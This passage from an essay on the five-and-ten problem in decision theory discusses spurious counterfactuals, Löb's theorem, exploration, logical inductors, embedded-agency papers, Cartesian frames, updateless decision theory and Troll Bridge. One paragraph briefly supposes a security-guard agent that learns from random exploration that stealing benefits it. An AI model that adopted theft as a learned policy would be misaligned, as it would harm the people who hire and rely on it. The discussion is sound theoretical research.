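The agent should obviously take bet a, but if it reasons as Lewis does, CDT recommends bet b. If it is going to take bet a, it expects $10 and believes that taking bet b would have involved a miracle and paid $11. If it is going to take bet b, it expects $1 and believes that taking bet a would have involved a miracle and paid nothing. Bet b looks better in both cases, so the agent takes it and gets $1. A similar pair of bets on the initial conditions causes the same problem for Dorr's view.

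This is very close to a spurious counterfactual. An agent that has settled on bet b values the $10 bet at $0 only because it isn't going to take that bet. Some philosophers reply that these are not genuine decisions, or that the cases are too strange for our judgments about them to count for much. That may be a fair defence of CDT as a theory for people, but it helps less with the program version of the five-and-ten problem, where the agent's code logically implies its output. Even a miracle couldn't make that program return 10 while every step follows its code. Demski and Garrabrant say that the need to reason about logical impossibilities rules out most existing accounts of counterfactuals.

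Gallow's own solution keeps all three claims and instead gives up the principle that if some things would have been true, then whatever follows from them would also have been true. To evaluate a counterfactual, one takes a causal model and intervenes on the variable in the "if" clause, so the solution again requires a causal graph. Gallow notes that writing down a model doesn't make it correct, since anyone can write one in which the result of the 2016 US presidential election depends on whether Gallow cut some toenails.

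Gallow offers conditions for a model to be correct, one of which is that the variables in an equation must not overlap. If you hadn't played cards, you wouldn't have played poker, but playing cards didn't cause you to play poker, because the poker was the card game. An agent's action overlaps with the states of its transistors in the same way, so a modeller can't simply add an action node to a transistor-level model and draw arrows between the action and the transistors. Another condition depends on which possible worlds are "not too different" from the actual one, and Gallow relies on our intuitive standards of similarity to decide this. A person can supply those standards, but an agent that had to build its own graph would need them spelled out.

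## Can the agent find the boundary itself, or do without it?

A random event can stand in for the missing action node. In the comments on abramdemski and Garrabrant's 2018 post, Gurkenglas proposed an agent that takes each bill with a probability above 0. The agent looks for a proof of how its expected payoff depends on these probabilities, then makes taking the better bill as likely as it can.

Suppose the agent proves the spurious result that taking the $5 yields 5 and taking the $10 yields 0. It then takes the $5 with probability 1 − ε and the $10 with a tiny probability ε. If the result were true, the average payoff would be 5(1 − ε) + 0ε = 5 − 5ε, but the real average is 5(1 − ε) + 10ε = 5 + 5ε. Acting on the result makes it false, so the Löbian argument fails.

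Garrabrant objected that this agent really does take the $10 now and then, rather than only doubting itself. Gurkenglas then made ε infinitesimal, smaller than every positive real number, so that the rare event never happens and serves only to prevent division by 0. Garrabrant compared this to giving the agent a private, endless string of random bits and having it take the unusual action only if every bit is 0. Garrabrant also granted that a true source of randomness "actually does let you implement CDT".

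This works because the random bits share no causes with the payoff. If they select the $10, the agent learns nothing about cosmic rays, its source code or anything else upstream, so conditioning on them gives the same answer as intervening on the action. But the bits must affect the payoff only through the action. Whoever gives the agent the bits has to promise this, and Garrabrant argued that the promise already gives the agent a causal counterfactual.

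The proposal also assumes that the payoff is linear in the probability. Suppose the agent calls heads or tails and wins if a predictor makes the same call. The predictor knows the agent's probability p of calling heads, but not the actual call, and picks whichever is less likely. The agent's chance of winning is then the smaller of p and 1 − p, which rises to 1/2 at p = 1/2 and then falls. Gurkenglas could handle this by treating each value of p as a separate action. Garrabrant replied that the agent still has to work out which kind of case it is in, and so what its probability influences.

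### A twin who has to match

Garrabrant's next example was meant to expose a separation between agent and environment that someone had "snuck in". The agent has a twin with the same source code. Each chooses between $5 and $10, and if they choose differently, both get nothing. The agent's payoffs are:

| | Twin takes $5 | Twin takes $10 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes $5 | $5 | $0 |
| Agent takes $10 | $0 | $10 |

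Let p be the probability that the agent takes the $10. The agent can prove that the twins' choices match, which gives an expected payoff of 5(1 − p) + 10p = 5 + 5p. Garrabrant argued that it can also prove, by Löb's theorem, that the twin takes the $5, which gives 5(1 − p) = 5 − 5p. Gurkenglas hadn't said what the agent should do with two conflicting formulas, so Garrabrant assumed that it would take the $5. A proof that both twins take the $5 would then lead both to take it, which is the condition for applying Löb's theorem. The agent ignores proofs about its own action because there is always a chance that it will do something else, but it accepts the same proof about its twin because the twin counts as part of the environment.

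Gurkenglas answered that the twin has random bits too, so the agent can't prove that they will match. If both already lean towards the $10, each can expect 10(1 − ε)² + 5ε², or almost $10. This is correct, but if both lean towards the $5 and the agent imagines only its own bits coming out differently, taking the $10 looks almost worthless.

A CDT agent can get stuck in the same way even with a correct graph. The source code has one arrow to the agent's action and one to the twin's, and the payoff depends on both actions. Intervening on the agent's action leaves the twin's as it was. If q is the probability that the twin takes the $10, then

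value of taking the $10 = 10q,

value of taking the $5 = 5(1 − q).

So CDT takes the $10 only if q is greater than 1/3. An agent that puts q at 20% expects $2 from taking the $10 and $4 from taking the $5, so it takes the $5. Its twin reasons the same way, both get $5, and the result seems to confirm their low estimate.

The older objection here is that CDT treats an identical copy as if it could choose differently, not that a graph is missing. Soares and Fallenstein make it with a prisoner's dilemma between two copies of one agent. If the opponent cooperates with probability p, cooperating is worth 2p and defecting is worth 2p + 1. CDT therefore defects whatever p is, and the copies get 1 each when they could have had 2. Many decision theorists accept defection because neither player's choice causes the other's, and they could defend taking the $5 against a pessimistic twin for the same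 reason. This dispute doesn't affect the ordinary five-and-ten problem, which has no twin.

### Trying the other bill

An agent might instead learn what taking the $10 pays by sometimes taking it. Garrabrant's *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (2017) explains what can go wrong if it never does. Its agent uses a logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements by running a market in which simulated traders bet on them. The agent takes whichever bill has the higher forecast payoff in this market. Suppose one trader starts with most of the money and bets that taking the $10 would pay badly, where the bets are void unless the agent takes the $10. These bets lower the market's forecast for the $10, so the agent takes the $5. The trader then gets its stake back and can do the same in the next round.

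The usual remedy is epsilon-exploration, in which the agent takes each action with some small probability ε, whatever it expects. The trader then loses money whenever the agent takes the $10, and the market's prices come to reflect what the $10 pays. Garrabrant's agent ends up taking the $10 in at least about a 1 − ε fraction of rounds. A commenter asked whether it would be enough for the market to assign each action a probability of at least ε. Another replied that the trader loses money only if the agent sometimes actually takes the $10.

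Demski and Garrabrant add that the agent must not be able to predict when it will explore. Otherwise it could treat exploration as a special case and learn nothing about its ordinary choices. They suggest that if the agent is too sure which action it will take, it should take a different one.

Exploration is dangerous when an action can't be undone, such as when the agent shuts itself off. The agent can also learn the wrong lesson from exploring, because taking an action at random may have different effects from choosing it. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent applying for a job as a security guard, with an interviewer who can read its source code. A random theft might not harm the agent, since the interviewer may not foresee it or may dismiss it as an anomaly. The agent could learn from such thefts that stealing benefits it. But if it stole as a matter of policy, the interviewer would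 see this in the code and not hire it.

In Garrabrant's version with the two bills, the agent gets a reward for taking the $10 and a much larger one for being predicted to take the $5. The predictor has the same beliefs as the agent, so it can't foresee exploration either. The prediction in an exploratory round is then the same whichever bill the agent takes, so taking the $10 always earns more. The agent learns to take the $10 and misses the larger reward.

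In the ordinary five-and-ten problem, a bill is worth the same whether the agent takes it at random or on purpose, so the agent can learn each bill's value by exploring if the choice comes up often enough. The agent doesn't need a causal graph, but it needs a record in which certain events count as its own actions.

### Predicting one's own actions

Two recent lines of work keep a record of this kind and have the agent predict its own entries. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes agents with beliefs about whole universes, each of which generates both the agent's observations and its actions. To plan, the agent has to extract from these beliefs a function from actions to observations. It can condition on an action, as in EDT, or intervene on it, which here means considering the action without treating it as evidence about which universe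 the agent is in. Meulemans and colleagues choose conditioning, which gives similar agents new ways to cooperate and suits current machine-learning models, since these estimate conditional probabilities and don't easily allow interventions.

Conditioning requires every action to have a probability above 0. Meulemans and colleagues call this assumption a "grain of uncertainty", and note that the agent can satisfy it by giving some weight to a universe in which everything is random. This gives every untaken action a value, though not necessarily the right one. Suppose an agent considers only two universes. In the first, which it thinks almost certain, its program always takes the $5 and gets $5. In the second, actions and payoffs are both random, with $0, $1, $5 and $10 equally likely. Conditioning on taking the $10 rules out the first universe and leaves the second, where the average payoff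 is $4. So the agent takes the $5, just as it does in the first universe.

Meulemans and colleagues prove that the agent's predictions become accurate along the actual history if the true universe is among its hypotheses. The illustration meets this condition, but the $10 never appears in its actual history. A richer set of hypotheses would include simple universes in which the payoff always matches the bill. An agent that favours simple hypotheses would probably do better with that set, though the grain of uncertainty alone doesn't guarantee this.

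Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, start from AIXI, an idealised agent that considers every computable environment and favours the simple ones. AIXI treats its own actions as coming from outside the world, whereas in Wyeth and Hutter's variant a single set of hypotheses has to explain actions and observations together. One of their test environments has two actions and a reward equal to the action, which is very close to the five-and-ten payoff rule. They prove that for some sequences of actions, the variant never becomes reliably confident of this rule. But the proof lets an adversary pick the actions, and they don't know whether the agent would produce such a sequence. Rescaling the probabilities so that they add up to 1 removes the problem for deterministic environments.

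Both frameworks treat the agent's actions as part of what a universe produces. But they represent the history as a list of alternating actions and observations, so the modeller has already marked which entries are the agent's actions, and the agent doesn't have to find them among transistors or lines of code.

### Finding agents by experiment

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) try to find the action node from data. They define agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions influenced the world differently. In one example, a mouse starts in the middle of a row of three squares and tries to go left or right, but the squares are icy and it slips the wrong way a quarter of the time. There is cheese on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. Trying to go right therefore gets the cheese 70% of the time (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1),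 and trying to go left gets it 30% of the time. If an experimenter makes the cheese more likely to be on the left, and the mouse has a chance to learn this, it starts trying to go left.

The experimenter then makes the mouse's choice of direction irrelevant to where it ends up. If the mouse stops responding to changes in the cheese's location, it was choosing its direction to get the cheese, and the choice counts as a decision. Kenton and colleagues give an algorithm that runs such tests across all the variables and labels each one as a decision, a goal or neither. They prove the labels are correct under five assumptions.

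Someone outside the system performs these interventions and must know how to measure and set every variable. An embedded agent would have to run the tests on itself. One of the theorem's five assumptions is that every agent chooses optimally after every intervention, but the five-and-ten problem calls that competence into question. The proof-searching agent doesn't meet this assumption, because it would return 5 both with the original payoffs and after an experimenter swapped them so that returning 5 brought $10 and returning 10 brought $5.

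The modeller also has to choose the variables. If the modeller leaves out the real decision, the algorithm labels the variables directly affected by that decision as decisions instead. Kenton and colleagues advise choosing variables that are logically independent, so that no value of one excludes a value of another. A deterministic program's text and its output can't meet this condition, because the text allows only one output.

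*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) argues that judging whether a system is an agent depends on prior choices, including where to draw its boundary and which causal variables to use. For a learning program built on a neural network, one could draw the boundary around the whole network and its random number generator, or around only the last few layers. Quantities such as the optimal policy can change with the boundary. The argument is philosophical rather than a formal proof. The paper leaves open how to choose a boundary, though it suggests that predictive or explanatory power might help.

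If an agent's boundary is a matter of choice, there may be no fact about it for the agent to discover. The agent still needs to choose well, since a bad choice can cost it $5. Demski and Garrabrant considered the similar idea that agents invent their own counterfactuals. They thought it did not solve the mystery, because intelligent agents do something in the real world that lets them make decisions.

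### Comparing boundaries

*Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) provides mathematics for comparing boundaries. A Cartesian frame consists of a set of actions, a set of environment states, and a function that gives the resulting world for each pair. If we write the frame as a table with a row for each action and a column for each state, the five-and-ten problem has two rows and one column, with outcomes $5 and $10.

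The twins' payoff table is also a Cartesian frame. Treating the twins as a single agent gives another frame, with one column and the rows "both take $5" and "both take $10". CDT's answer depends on q in the first frame, but taking the $10 is clearly better in the second. Demski and Garrabrant likewise say that whether you seem to control both copies or only your own depends on where you draw the boundary around yourself.

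The theory can also translate a frame from a detailed description of the world to a coarser one, and express how one agent is part of another. But it assumes that the agent can freely choose among its actions. It doesn't explain how a program with only one possible output comes to have two rows, or which frame the program should use. Garrabrant hoped that successors to Cartesian frames would eliminate the question of whether to use CDT or EDT, in a conversation that Bensinger published as *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory* (2021).

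### Proofs without a graph

Proof-based updateless decision theory avoids the boundary by reasoning directly about the agent's program and the universe's. Soares and Fallenstein's version runs roughly as follows:

```
UDT(U, A):
    for each outcome o, from best to worst:
        for each action a:
            if "if A() = a then U() = o" has a proof:   return a
    return the first action on the list
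```

This defines good choice but is not a practical program, since it needs an oracle to determine whether a proof exists. It uses the same material conditional as the agent that takes the $5, but it takes the $10.

To see why, let A be this procedure, and suppose it tries the action 5 first. It starts with the best outcome, $10, and checks whether "if A() = 5 then U() = 10" has a proof. Since U() is 5 when A() is 5, a proof could exist only if the system could also prove that A() is not 5. But the procedure would then return 5, and the system would have proved a falsehood. If the system proves only truths, there is no such proof. The procedure moves on to the action 10, finds the easy proof of "if A() = 10 then U() = 10", and takes the $10.

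The order of the search prevents the original program's error. If the system could prove that the agent won't take some action, that action would appear to bring the best outcome, so the agent would have a reason to take it. In the original program, the spurious proof gave the agent a reason to reject the $10. Soares and Fallenstein cite Benson-Tilsen for the general result that the procedure, when it evaluates itself, gets the best outcome it can prove attainable.

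That result doesn't extend to other programs, so the procedure can wrongly recommend Med for the program that always outputs Low. Because the recommendation has no effect on that program, no contradiction prevents the spurious proof.

The procedure also needs a proof that a good action leads to a good outcome. Such a proof may not exist if the world involves chance, or if other agents are searching for proofs about what the procedure will do. Soares and Fallenstein consider using expected payoffs instead, but then the agent again has to condition on actions with probability 0.

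### Defying one's own predictions

A proof-based agent can also follow the chicken rule, which makes it take any action it proves it won't take. If its proof system is sound, the agent can never prove in advance that it won't take the $10, so no conditional about the $10 is provable merely because its first half is false. In the 2018 thread, Garrabrant said that such an agent, given enough time, will prove the correct payoff for each bill. The rule serves roughly the same purpose for proofs as exploration does for learning, but a consistent agent never has to take an action because of the rule.

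Garrabrant also described a weakness in the rule, which came out of work on reasoners that draw every conclusion that follows from what they have proved. A less systematic prover might prove "I take the $5 and 1 + 1 = 2" without proving "I take the $5". This wouldn't trigger the rule, and the prover could still complete the Löbian argument.

In a problem called Troll Bridge, the rule hurts the agent. Crossing a bridge safely is worth 10 and staying put is worth 0. If the agent crosses because its proof system is inconsistent, a troll blows up the bridge and the crossing is worth −10. Suppose the system proves that crossing leads to an explosion. If the agent crosses anyway, it either acted against a proof that it wouldn't cross or found another proof that crossing is better than staying put. In both cases the system is inconsistent, so the troll blows up the bridge. The system can prove each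 step of this argument, so by Löb's theorem it proves that crossing leads to an explosion. The agent therefore stays put, although a consistent agent could have crossed safely.

In the *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, Demski says that EDT fails on Troll Bridge, while variants of functional decision theory often succeed. Under functional decision theory, the agent considers what would happen if its algorithm had a different output. Yudkowsky and Soares present this as an intervention on a node that stands for the algorithm. The intervention can leave the agent's belief in its own consistency unchanged, so crossing looks safe. But it again requires a graph with the right node.
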